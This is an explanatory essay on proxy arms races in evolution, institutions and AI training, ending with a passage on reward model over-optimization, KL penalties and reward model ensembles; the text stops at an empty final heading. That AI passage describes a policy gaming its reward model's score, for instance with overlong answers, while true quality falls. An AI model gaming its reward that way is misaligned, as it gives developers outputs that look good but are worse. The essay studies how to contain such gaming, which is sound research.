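# How Evolved and Social Systems Contain Proxy Arms Races, and What Carries Over to AI Training

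## What is a proxy arms race, and when is it contained?

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something hard to observe directly. Ministries use test scores as a stand-in for learning, peahens choose mates by their plumage, and AI developers train chatbots against a score that predicts human approval. Anyone who gains from a high score, or whose genes spread because of one, tends over time to reach it by the easiest route, which often doesn't require the quality the score stands for. When the judges respond by raising the threshold or adding a criterion, and those being judged adapt in turn, the two sides are in a proxy arms race.

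Economists call the underlying problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy. The popular wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, overstates the problem. Many animal signals still track the quality of the animal that gives them, despite strong pressure to exaggerate. The puzzle is why some measures keep working under pressure while others fail.

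### Regulator, agent, proxy and goal

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common vocabulary for such cases. A regulator is the part of a system that tries to bring about some state of affairs, its goal, by giving feedback to agents. An agent is anyone or anything the regulator rewards or selects, and a proxy is an output or trait of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal.

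Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. The officials were the regulator, the goal was fewer rats, the proxy was rat tails, and the residents were the agents. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

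These terms apply even where no mind is involved. When we call her chicks' fitness a peahen's goal, we mean that natural selection favours hens whose choices produce fit chicks, not that she has any idea of their fitness. Gaming likewise means raising the proxy without a matching gain in the goal, whether or not anybody intends it.

Regulators can rarely reward the goal itself, although doing so would work better. Hanoi could not run a continuous census of its rats, and no regulator can foresee every consequence of what an agent does. A regulator that has to choose among agents also needs to rank them, which in practice means reducing many considerations to one scale. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, adds the shortage of time. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept the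 paper, but that information does not yet exist.

According to John and colleagues, a system comes under pressure towards proxy failure, their term for a proxy diverging from its goal, when two conditions hold together. First, the regulator's feedback must depend on the proxy and have consequences for the agents. Second, the system must be complex enough to contain ways of producing the proxy that are at least partly independent of the goal, as breeding rats was. They expect more complex systems to offer more such ways, though they say nobody has yet tested this rigorously.

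Pressure on a proxy does not always make things worse. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) discusses a toy case in which happiness and beauty matter equally, but the proxy counts only happiness. Resources are limited, and each further unit of either good takes more resources than the last. If there are 3 units of each at the start, for a total of 6, pushing the proxy as far as resources allow raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, so the total falls to about 4.25. If there are only 2 units of each at the start, the same push ends at the same point, which is slightly better than the original total of 4. In this case, how much harm the proxy does depends on how good things were beforehand and how far the neglected good can fall.

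### The proxy treadmill in pregnancy

McCoy and Haig (2020), in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, coined the term "proxy treadmill" for the cycle in which agents game a proxy, the regulator raises, changes or adds to its criteria, and agents game the new criteria. Their main example is early human pregnancy. Pregnancy demands a great deal from the mother, so selection favours mothers whose bodies stop investing in a weak embryo early. At least 22 percent of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70 percent, die in the first month after conception.

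One of the checks works through hormones. After ovulation, the ruptured follicle in the ovary becomes the corpus luteum, which makes progesterone. Without progesterone, the womb sheds its lining, along with any embryo. The corpus luteum keeps working only while it is stimulated by luteinizing hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland. The amount of stimulation it needs rises steeply, so menstruation follows two weeks after ovulation unless the stimulation increases to match.

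The embryo can provide that stimulus. Embryos of humans, apes and monkeys release chorionic gonadotropin (CG), a placental version of LH that acts on the corpus luteum in the same way. McCoy and Haig conjecture that CG began as a forgery that let embryos skip whatever check had existed before. The amount of CG that mothers required then rose, and CG became a test in its own right. An embryo can make a lot of it only if its machinery for building proteins and attaching sugars to them works, so healthier embryos made more.

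Embryos then evolved easier ways to meet the maternal requirement. Extra copies of a gene for CG raise the rate of production, and humans now carry six copies in each set of chromosomes, while rhesus macaques carry three. A change in the molecule's structure also keeps it in the blood longer, which raises the level without extra production. LH has a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes, while estimates for human CG run from 11 to 462 hours. Even at 11 hours, the same rate of production sustains about 26 times as much CG as LH in circulation. These features gave embryos an advantage unrelated to their health, until the features spread and the maternal requirement rose again.

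John and colleagues use the case to illustrate three marks of a treadmill. Instability is the lack of a lasting equilibrium, because each advantage leads to a response, which creates a new advantage. Escalation is more of the same proxy, here the growing quantity of CG that embryos produce and mothers' bodies require. Elaboration is a change in the kind of proxy, either a modified one, such as the longer-lived molecule, or an additional one.

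The gene counts and half-lives were measured, but the order of events is inferred. Comparisons between species give that order some support. Mammals that make no CG do not show the steep rise in the LH requirement. Horses evolved CG independently, and it also lasts longer than horse LH, which the body clears 5.7 times as fast. But McCoy and Haig present no measurements of whether CG now reveals less about an embryo's health than it once did.

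### Why old criteria linger

In mate choice, regulators mostly cannot drop a proxy once it stops being informative, which makes the treadmill more wasteful. Suppose that red feathers no longer reveal much about a male bird's health. A female who ignores redness and mates with a dull, healthy male will tend to have dull sons. Other females still prefer red and will pass those sons over, so she will tend to have fewer grandchildren. The preference for redness therefore survives, and females add a new criterion, such as a vigorous dance. McCoy and Haig, who take the argument about sons from the geneticist R. A. Fisher, call the leftover criterion "aesthetic residue". John and colleagues add that selection on the regulator may be weak, and that a poor proxy can be worth keeping when a better one requires more resources. Braganza calls the social version lock-in, and his examples include standardized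 tests and the journal impact factor, which remain in use despite widespread dissatisfaction.

McCoy and Haig's human parallel is grade inflation at Princeton University. The share of A grades there rose from 30 to 48 percent between 1974 and 2003, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Grading, Unbound*. In April 2004 the faculty voted two to one for a nonbinding limit that would keep A-range grades below 35 percent in each department, as Marks reported in *Princeton Adopts Grading Limits*. The vote solved a coordination problem within the university. *Departments key to policy's success* (The Daily Princetonian, 2006) quotes the dean of the college as having written that no single department had an incentive to grade harder alone. With a shared standard, each department could expect the others to grade harder too, so they could all change at once. A-range grades fell from 47.9 percent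 in 2002–03 to 39.7 percent in 2008–09, by Princeton's own figures. Peer institutions did not follow, and the faculty abolished the target in October 2014.

McCoy and Haig read the episode as a case of a university being penalized for acting alone. The official account, Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014), supports only part of that reading. The committee that reviewed the policy found no measurable harm to students' chances with graduate schools, fellowships or employers. It objected to the stress on students, the habit of mistaking targets for quotas, and an impression among applicants that good work might go unrewarded. A worse reputation with applicants is a competitive disadvantage, but a milder one than damaged careers. The committee also found that grades had begun to fall a year before the policy, as the faculty became more aware of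 the issue, so the target does not explain the whole decline. As with the birds, there was a penalty, or the fear of one, for moving first, but the parallel is inexact because a university issues grades for others to read, whereas a female bird reads the signal herself. Cipriano (2026) reported in *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* that two-thirds of Princeton's course grades are now in the A range.

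### Inflation and loss of information

A rise of that kind is inflation, a general increase in proxy levels. It does not follow that grades have become less informative. A simple model keeps the two apart:

score = quality + gaming + noise

Quality is what the regulator wants to measure, gaming is whatever the agent adds to the score without improving quality, and noise is luck in the measurement. If every agent adds ten points through gaming, the ranking stays the same, and a regulator that raises its threshold by ten points will select the same agents as before.

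Unequal gaming does the damage. When quality, gaming and noise are independent of one another, the correlation between score and quality is

√[variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of gaming + variance of noise)]

If the variance of quality is 1 and the variance of noise is 0.25, the correlation between the proxy and quality is 0.89 when gaming does not vary. It falls to 0.82 when the variance of gaming is 0.25, to 0.67 when it is 1, and to 0.44 when it is 4. In the formula, the average amount of gaming does not affect the correlation.

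A new trick therefore does most of its harm while it is spreading. Suppose a gene adds 2 units to the score of every embryo that carries it. When half the embryos carry it, the gaming variance is 1 and the correlation is 0.67. Once all of them carry it, the correlation returns to 0.89, and only the higher level of hormone remains. Similarly, dwarf mongooses do handstands to leave their scent higher up, and McCoy and Haig suggest that once the habit had spread through the population, the height of a mark would again reflect the size of the animal. How long the uninformative periods last depends on how fast each side adapts.

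*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) provides the formal theory of unequal gaming. Agents in its model differ in their natural action, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging, and in their gaming ability, meaning how easily they can push that action higher. An observer sees only the action, and cannot tell a high natural level from a talent for gaming. As the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Showing the same data to more observers can raise the stakes, and so make the data less informative for those who already relied on it.

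If better agents also find it easier to raise their scores, the scores can rank them correctly however much effort everybody wastes on gaming. In the numerical example, with a gaming variance of 1, the score is more informative than it would be without gaming if gaming and quality have a correlation above roughly 0.72. There is also empirical evidence for this. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardized test, some as a low-stakes check on their school and others as the entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with rich students preparing for it. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted how students did in college better than the low-stakes scores did. Family income may also help students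 in college, so scores that predict outcomes better don't necessarily measure ability better. Even so, the study gives a reason not to assume that gaming is independent of quality.

Grades also have a ceiling, so even perfectly equal inflation squeezes the best students together at the top. Clarence Rowley, the engineering professor who chaired Princeton's review committee, told Cipriano that inflation blurs the line between adequate and exceptional work. In the same article, the economist Smita Brunnermeier disputes that standards have slipped in her department, where she thinks students have more resources and hand in better work. Settling that disagreement would require examining the work itself, because real improvement and uniform gaming raise grades in the same way.

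If gaming grows with the stakes, a regulator might put less weight on the proxy. Frankel and Kartik's follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), analyzes this for a regulator that sets its decisions in proportion to the observed action. The gaming part of that action is proportional to the agent's gaming ability times the weight the regulator gives the data, so halving the weight cuts the variance of gaming to a quarter. A regulator that keeps re-estimating the best weight from the latest data may settle at a fixed point, which is 0.7 in their illustration. They prove that it would do better to commit to a lower weight, say 0.6, and keep it even when the resulting cleaner data seem to justify 0.75. Near the fixed point, a small cut in weight adds very little error to the decisions and makes the data noticeably better.

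The gain can be modest. If gaming at full weight would vary as much as quality does, and the two are uncorrelated, their formulas give a fixed point of 0.68 and a best weight of 0.59. Using the best weight instead of the fixed point reduces squared error by about 9 percent. The model also treats all gaming as waste. Frankel and Kartik note in their 2020 slides that the best weight is higher when the effort to raise a score is itself productive.

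### Reward models and policies

In AI training, the proxy is the score from a reward model, which developers train to predict human judgements of a system's outputs. They often collect these judgements by asking people which of two answers is better. The agent is the policy, the AI model in training, and the regulator is the training process, which repeatedly adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher. The goal is output that is actually good, which people cannot check across millions of answers. Both of John and colleagues' conditions hold, since the score steers the training and an answer can score well for reasons other than being right. The policy can game the score without intending to, because training strengthens whatever raised the score. In the score model, the dangerous quantity is the variation in gaming among the policy's possible outputs, because training favours the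 higher-scoring ones. Training that goes on too long can reach over-optimization, the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

### What counts as containment

A regulator has contained the race when its proxy stays informative enough for its purpose without taking more resources than the regulator can spare, even though gaming continues. How informative the proxy must be depends on that purpose. A check that only has to weed out the weakest embryos still works when many score near the top, but the same crowding would ruin an exam meant to find the best student. Animals and institutions contain the race in several ways: they judge by several cues at once, change or hide the measure, adapt faster than the agents, or audit, which means checking a sample of cases more directly and with more resources. For each method, it is useful to ask what it denies the agent, what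 resources it takes, and how it fails.

In pregnancy, the mother's body responds by raising the threshold, so an embryo gains no advantage from a trick that all the others already have. But ever more hormone is needed for the same result, and the remedy fails each time a new trick reaches some embryos before the rest. Putting less weight on the proxy reduces the benefit of gaming, but it also means ignoring some good information. This remedy fails under competition. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that discounts credit data is at a disadvantage when its rivals use the data in full. The same problem kept any single Princeton department from grading harder on its own.

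## Does judging by several cues make gaming harder?

A regulator that doubts one proxy can check a second as well. How much this helps depends on what the two proxies share. If the trick that raises the first does nothing for the second, an agent needs either several tricks or the quality itself. If the same thing distorts both, they will agree and both be wrong, like two thermometers in the same patch of sun.

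### Backup signals and multiple messages

Biologists have proposed several explanations for why many male animals have more than one ornament, and two of these treat the ornaments as informative. In the first, called backup signals, each ornament is a noisy indicator of the same quality. A male's colour, song and dance might all reflect his general condition, so a female who attends to all three gets a better estimate than she would from any one. In the second, called multiple messages, each ornament indicates a different quality. Colour might indicate resistance to parasites, for example, while song indicates tolerance of harmful substances.

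The distinction affects whether attending to an extra cue is worthwhile. Van Doorn and Weissing (2004), in *The Evolution of Female Preferences for Multiple Indicators of Quality*, simulated a population whose members carry genes for two ornaments, two preferences and two components of quality. Choosy females survive less well, and the model can make survival especially poor for those that attend to both ornaments. When both ornaments gave the same information, a preference for the second evolved only if attending to both reduced survival slightly. Otherwise the females ended up with one preference, since the other reduced survival and added no information. When the ornaments gave independent information, both preferences could evolve even if attending to both reduced survival a lot.

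Van Doorn and Weissing point out that there may be no single most reliable ornament, whereas earlier models had implied that females should attend only to the most reliable one. In their numerical example, a male who is good on the first component of quality grows an ornament twice as large as a poor male does for the same investment, but being good on the second component makes it only about 1 percent larger. That ornament is an excellent guide to the first component and nearly useless for the second, and the reverse may be true of a different ornament.

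Displays can also contain less information than the number of ornaments suggests. Van Doorn and Weissing cite a study in which female red junglefowl chose mates by comb size and ignored the other ornaments of head and plumage. They also cite comparative work on birds, which found that ornaments depended far less on a male's condition in species with several ornaments than in species with only one. Leftover criteria of the kind McCoy and Haig describe would produce that pattern. But other studies have found several signals in one species that all track condition.

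### Blue plastic and satin bowerbirds

A field experiment in Australia came close to testing how much the other cues matter when one is faked. Male satin bowerbirds build a stick structure called a bower and decorate the platform in front of it, often with blue objects. Coleman, Patricelli and Borgia (2004), in *Variable female preferences drive complex male displays*, paired males with similar past mating success and gave one of each pair extra decorations. They added 20 blue plastic tiles in 1999, and 20 tiles and 50 strands of blue plastic in 2000. Video cameras recorded every courtship and mating at 24 bowers in 1999 and 28 in 2000, so the researchers could reconstruct the choices of 52 females in the first year and 64 in the second.

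Females choose in stages. Most first visit several bowers while the owners are away. They return to some for courtship, during which the male runs across the platform with his wings out and feathers raised, buzzing loudly. Then they spend about a week building a nest, go back to a few of the same males for more courtship, and typically mate with one.

After the early visits, females of every age were more likely to return to bowers with added plastic. After the first courtships, females in their first or second year of mating still favoured the decorated bowers, but those with at least two years' experience did not. The experienced females responded to the intensity of the male's display, which explained 38 percent of the variation among males in how many of these females came back. Among younger females it explained 7 percent or less, too little to distinguish from chance. Experienced females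 did not prefer to mate with males with decorated bowers in either year of the experiment, whereas both younger groups did in 2000, when the experiment included more males and more plastic.

The plastic raised a proxy without improving the bird, and the two groups of males displayed with about the same intensity. A second cue therefore seems to have protected the experienced females from being misled by the plastic. The younger females saw the same displays but weren't protected. Coleman and colleagues suspect that intense displays threaten young females, who may be unable to assess them. If so, an extra cue doesn't help a regulator that can't assess it. Even for the experienced females the protection was partial, because the plastic still got its owner onto their shortlist. The experiment also doesn't show that they ended up with fitter mates, only that the plastic had stopped influencing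 them by their final choice.

Display intensity itself combines several cues, since the researchers scored it from the distance a male ran, his position, his raised feathers and his spread wings. McCoy and Haig suggest that vigour is harder to fake when a display tests it in several physical ways at once, such as singing, drumming and moving the whole body. These all draw on the same stamina, but a shortcut for one is unlikely to help with the others. For example, John and colleagues describe male birds that have evolved feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment, but these feathers don't help them dance. McCoy and Haig's suggestion is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring how often such displays deceive. There is better evidence that females choose males on performance. *Evolution and function of multimodal courtship displays* collects studies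 in which females favoured a higher rate or intensity of display, longer courtship or, in the golden-collared manakin, better motor skills.

### Where redundancy runs out

The arithmetic of backup signals puts a limit on what they can achieve. Suppose that each of n cues equals the true quality plus an error with variance s², and that the errors of any two cues have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the mean:

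s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

With five cues and independent errors, the error in their average is 0.2s², a fifth of the error in a single cue. If r is 0.5, five cues leave 0.6s², more than the 0.5s² that two independent cues would leave. A hundred cues leave about 0.505s². Averaging removes only the part of the error that the cues do not share, so the error never falls below rs², however many cues the regulator adds.

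Averaging several cues can remove noise, as a study of captive budgerigars illustrates. In *An integrative measure of cognitive performance, but not individual task performance*, males' combined performance on several tasks was linked to their reproductive output, although performance on no single task was. This would be expected if each task is a noisy measure of a common ability, but a sample of only 30 males is modest evidence. The result also concerns only noise, not gaming, because the birds were not competing to raise their test scores.

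Averaging several cues reduces noise, but it may not reduce gaming. In the previous section's score model, the correlation between score and quality fell to 0.44 when gaming had four times the variance of quality. Suppose the regulator averages five such cues. If agents need a separate trick for each cue, and skill at one trick is unrelated to skill at another, the correlation rises to 0.74. If one trick raises all five cues equally, the correlation stays at 0.44, because averaging removes most of the noise but none of the gaming.

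When a score averages five cues, a trick that adds a point to one cue raises the score by a fifth of a point, while a shared trick that adds a point to every cue raises it by a whole point. Agents under selection should therefore come to rely on shared tricks when these don't take much more effort. A regulator that measures r before anything depends on the cues may later find that the errors have become more correlated. The same worry applies to averaging several reward models in AI training, if they all score the same feature of an answer too highly.

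### Averages, minimums and products

The rule for combining cues also matters, because it determines where an agent gains most from its effort. Suppose an agent scores 50, 60 and 70 on three cues, and gaming takes 1 unit of effort per point on the first cue and 5 units per point on each of the others. If the regulator uses the average, the agent can raise it from 60 to 75 by adding 45 points to the first cue, which takes 45 units of effort. If the regulator uses the lowest score, the agent must bring all three up to 75. That also takes 45 points, but 20 of them are on the harder cues, so the total effort is 125 units.

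Scoring by the minimum therefore blocks an agent that exploits one weak cue and neglects the rest. John and colleagues retell an anecdote they call apocryphal, about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when the authorities rewarded the number of nails, and one huge nail when they rewarded weight. If the authorities had rewarded the average of the two scores, either trick might still have worked, because an extreme score on one measure can make up for a poor score on the other. If they had rewarded the minimum, the factory would have needed both a respectable number of nails and a respectable total weight, though it could still have used bad steel, which neither measure penalizes.

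Judging by the lowest cue has a drawback, because it gives bad luck more influence than averaging does. If five cues are backup signals with independent, normally distributed errors of variance s², the lowest of the five has an error variance of about 0.45s², more than twice the 0.2s² of their mean. An average suits backup signals, where a low reading may be an accident. A minimum makes more sense for multiple messages when each quality is essential. For example, a driving test should fail a candidate who knows the rules perfectly but cannot brake.

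Multiplying the cues is a compromise. With scores of 2 and 8, the product is 16. An extra point on the higher cue makes it 18, but an extra point on the lower one makes it 24, so the agent gains more by raising its lower score. If the scores were averaged, an extra point on either cue would add the same amount.

Animals may use rules of this kind, but it is hard to tell which ones. In *Mate choice decision rules*, Burley, Hamedani and Symanski (2018) grouped captive zebra finches, four males with two females, and used each male in two groups. They had raised the males on different diets so their ornaments would vary more. Statistical models that combined beak colour with the size of the chestnut cheek patch best predicted the males' success in finding a partner. The results did not support the rival idea that females switch to other traits when beaks vary too little to be a useful guide.

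In a follow-up experiment, Burley and colleagues reddened some beaks with marker pens and trimmed some cheek patches by about 15 percent. The results again fitted a combined preference, so beak colour counted even when some of it was artificial. Combining cues limits what a forged cue can achieve by itself, even if the female doesn't detect the forgery.

No rule for combining scores protects against a trick that raises all of them at once. If the agent in the example finds a way to add 15 points to all three scores, its average and its minimum both rise by 15. McCoy and Haig note, for example, that some schools encourage weak pupils to stay home on test days, which raises the school's average in every subject tested that day.

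### Which measures belong in a contract?

Economists have studied a similar question about which measures of a worker's performance an employer should use to set pay. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) analyzes when adding an imperfect measure is better than paying for results alone. In its model, the employer cannot see how much effort the worker chooses to make, and the worker dislikes both effort and risk. Because results also depend on luck, paying for results makes the worker bear that risk. Another measure helps if it provides information about effort that the results do not, because the employer can then reward effort while making pay depend less on luck.

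In economics, the informativeness principle holds that a contract should include every signal that is informative about effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* states it this way and notes that economists regard it as perhaps the most robust result in the field.

A signal can be informative even if the worker doesn't produce it. If a firm's profit depends on its manager's effort and on the state of the market, an employer can learn a good deal about the market from the profits of rival firms. Paying the manager for doing better than rivals therefore removes some of the luck. In the earlier formula, this removes some of the error shared by all measures of the firm's own success, which averaging those measures could not do. The manager also has little influence over the rivals' accounts, so the comparison is harder to game than another internal target.

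Later work limits how far employers should take the principle. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb show that the gains from more precise measures shrink towards zero as the conflict between employer and worker weakens, which may justify letting some luck affect a manager's pay. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, consider a worker who must be motivated both to develop a new project and to announce honestly when it is ready. In that setting, whether a measure belongs in the contract depends on the severity of the conflict as well as on whether the measure is informative.

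The principle has a more basic limitation when applied to gaming. The worker in Holmström's 1979 model chooses only effort, and so cannot raise a measure without benefiting the employer. The principle explains how to use several measures to reduce the influence of luck, but it does not guarantee that a measure will stay informative once people's pay depends on it.

### Work that no measure captures

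Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how he moved from narrow models of pay for performance to a broader view, in which employees have several tasks and firms use many instruments besides money. As part of that change, he and Paul Milgrom published a multitask model in 1991. In it, strong rewards for the tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from those it cannot, so the more the unmeasured work matters, the weaker the rewards for measured work should be. John and colleagues describe weaker incentives as a recurring result of economic models in which workers can distort a measure, and give the risk of proxy failure as the reason so many firms pay fixed wages. By contrast, Lincoln Electric paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

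A small example connects the strength of incentives to the number of cues. Suppose a teacher can put effort t into teaching and effort d into drilling pupils for a test. Teaching adds t to what the pupils learn, drilling adds nothing, and the test score rises by t + d. Each kind of effort costs the teacher half its square. If pay rises by b for each point of the score, the teacher will choose t = b and d = b. Learning minus the cost of all this effort is then

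b − b²

which is highest when b is 1/2, where it equals 1/4. If drilling were impossible, the best value of b would be 1 and the result would be worth 1/2. The possibility of drilling halves both the best incentive and its benefit.

The school could also use a classroom observation score, which good teaching raises but the teacher can inflate by rehearsing lessons for the observer. If pay depends on the average of the two scores, teaching still earns b because it raises both, while drilling and rehearsing each raise only one and earn b/2. The best value of b rises to 2/3 and the benefit to 1/3. With n cues and a separate trick for each, the best incentive is n/(n + 1) and the benefit is n/(2n + 2). If a single trick works on every cue, they return to 1/2 and 1/4, whatever n is. Adding cues therefore justifies stronger incentives only to the extent that gaming them takes separate effort.

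In this example, only learning and wasted effort matter. Real schools also care about outcomes that neither a test nor an observer measures well, such as whether pupils will keep reading after they leave. When a teacher's time is limited, adding a second measure that misses the same outcomes as the first may draw even more effort away from them.

Evidence from high-stakes testing in American schools fits the concern. McCoy and Haig cite research showing that test scores in Texas rose steeply after the state attached consequences to them, but skills such as reading did not improve and gaps between ethnic groups persisted or widened. In Chicago, teachers steered weak pupils away from the subjects that counted towards performance ratings, which shows that a school judged on several subjects can respond by changing who takes them.

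The Measures of Effective Teaching project, an American study, compared several ways of weighting test gains, classroom observations and pupil surveys. The results had few consequences for the teachers who took part, so they had no strong reason to influence them. The study could therefore show which weighting gave the most stable ratings under those conditions, but not how that weighting would perform once jobs or pay depended on it, when teachers might rehearse for observers or court their pupils' approval. It also couldn't show whether each of these tricks would raise only one measure, which determines how well the combination protects against gaming.

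### The cost of another cue

Each added cue gives agents another target, which honest agents have to meet too. McCoy and Haig describe how such demands build up between Twitter bots and the software that detects them. A bot has to imitate each new sign of being human as well as the old ones, while the software has to keep finding more signs. McCoy and Haig suggest that US tax law has become so elaborate for similar reasons.

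In the teaching example, going from one cue to two adds a benefit of 1/12, or about 0.083. Going from two to three adds 0.042, from three to four 0.025, and from four to five 0.017. If running each cue offsets 0.02 of the benefit, counting both honest teachers' time and the school's, the school should stop at four. This assumes the favourable case, in which each new cue requires a new trick. If one trick works on all the cues, even a second cue is not worth adding.

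An extra cue is easiest to justify when it covers something that agents have been sacrificing. In another of McCoy and Haig's examples, food manufacturers added sugar to products and sold them as "low-fat". A label that shows sugar as well as fat prevents that substitution, which a second, more accurate measurement of fat would not do. But makers of honest products then have to measure and print both figures, even after the trick has disappeared.

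## Do several reward models together resist gaming better than one?

A developer who distrusts one reward model can train several and combine their scores. As with any set of cues, this adds little if the models make the same mistakes. Understanding how a single reward model fails helps to determine whether they do.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring over-optimization with people takes many ratings, because someone has to judge new answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.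 They then raised the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, many small updates to the policy make high-scoring answers more likely.

Both methods move the output away from what the starting policy would have produced. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become and averages it over the answers the new policy gives. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula:

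KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 6, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. If d is the square root of the KL and the starting policy scores zero, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the improvement erodes. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. The gain falls to zero when d is 4, which would take about 24 million answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d equals α/β − 1, and its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n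 = 60,000.

The fall in quality is harder to explain than the slow-down. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scorers selects partly for luck, so quality rises by only a fraction of the rise in score. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. With the variances of 1 and 0.25 used earlier, each extra point of score brings 0.8 of a point of quality, however hard the selection, so this kind of noise never makes quality fall.

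Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Training against that reward model then produces answers longer than any in the data. The extra length no longer helps, but the score keeps rising. An ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined, can prevent this only if its members make different errors on unfamiliar answers.

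Bigger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More training data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Over-optimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. Correcting for length did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

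### The KL penalty

Developers commonly restrain reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

training reward = reward-model score − c × log(new probability of the answer ÷ starting probability)

If c is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses 0.46 points. The penalty is the same whether the answer became more likely because it is better or because it games the score.

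In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A penalty that works this way only limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, while an ensemble is meant to raise the gold score at a given distance.

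### Three rules for combining five scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble. Mean optimization uses the average score, worst-case optimization uses the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer.

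Suppose that five reward models score four answers to the same prompt, and that λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and ordinary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.52 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Excellent, underrated by one model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.92 |

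When one model overrates a bad answer, the mean ranks that answer above the sound answer, while the other two rules rank it lower. The mean offers some protection, since the bad answer would have lost if the faulty model had scored it below 6. When all five models overrate the bad answer, every rule ranks it first. Their scores then have zero variance, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

The cautious rules can also reject good answers. Four of the five models score the excellent answer highly, but it loses to the ordinary one under both rules. A policy trained with these rules will tend to avoid answers on which the reward models disagree, including some that should win.

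### When the errors differ

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in a setting like Gao and colleagues', with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. They fine-tuned the five members of each ensemble from the same pretrained model on the same data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the part that outputs the score. Human raters often disagree, so the researchers also ran a version with 25 percent of the labels reversed.

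The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30 percent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 percent when they were noisy. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimization with either kind of label. Taking the mean did lead to over-optimization with noisy labels, as expected if one member's large errors can still shift the average.

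Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only after the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

The cautious rules seem to have worked by steering the policy away from answers that only some of the reward models overrated. With noisy labels, training against the mean made the variance among the five models' scores grow to about 2.5 times its starting value. With a penalty on disagreement, it grew by only about 20 percent. Adding a fourth model to a group of three made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth usually made little.

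These are strong results for a method that only requires the developer to repeat the fine-tuning. But the experiment favoured ensembles in two ways. Labels reversed at random don't point in any consistent direction, so they are unlikely to give all five models the same flaw. And because the gold model defined which answers were better, the experiment could not include human raters' systematic mistakes, such as preferring a confident answer to a correct one. Every reward model trained on those raters' judgements would learn the same preference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments also omit the difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

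### When the errors are shared

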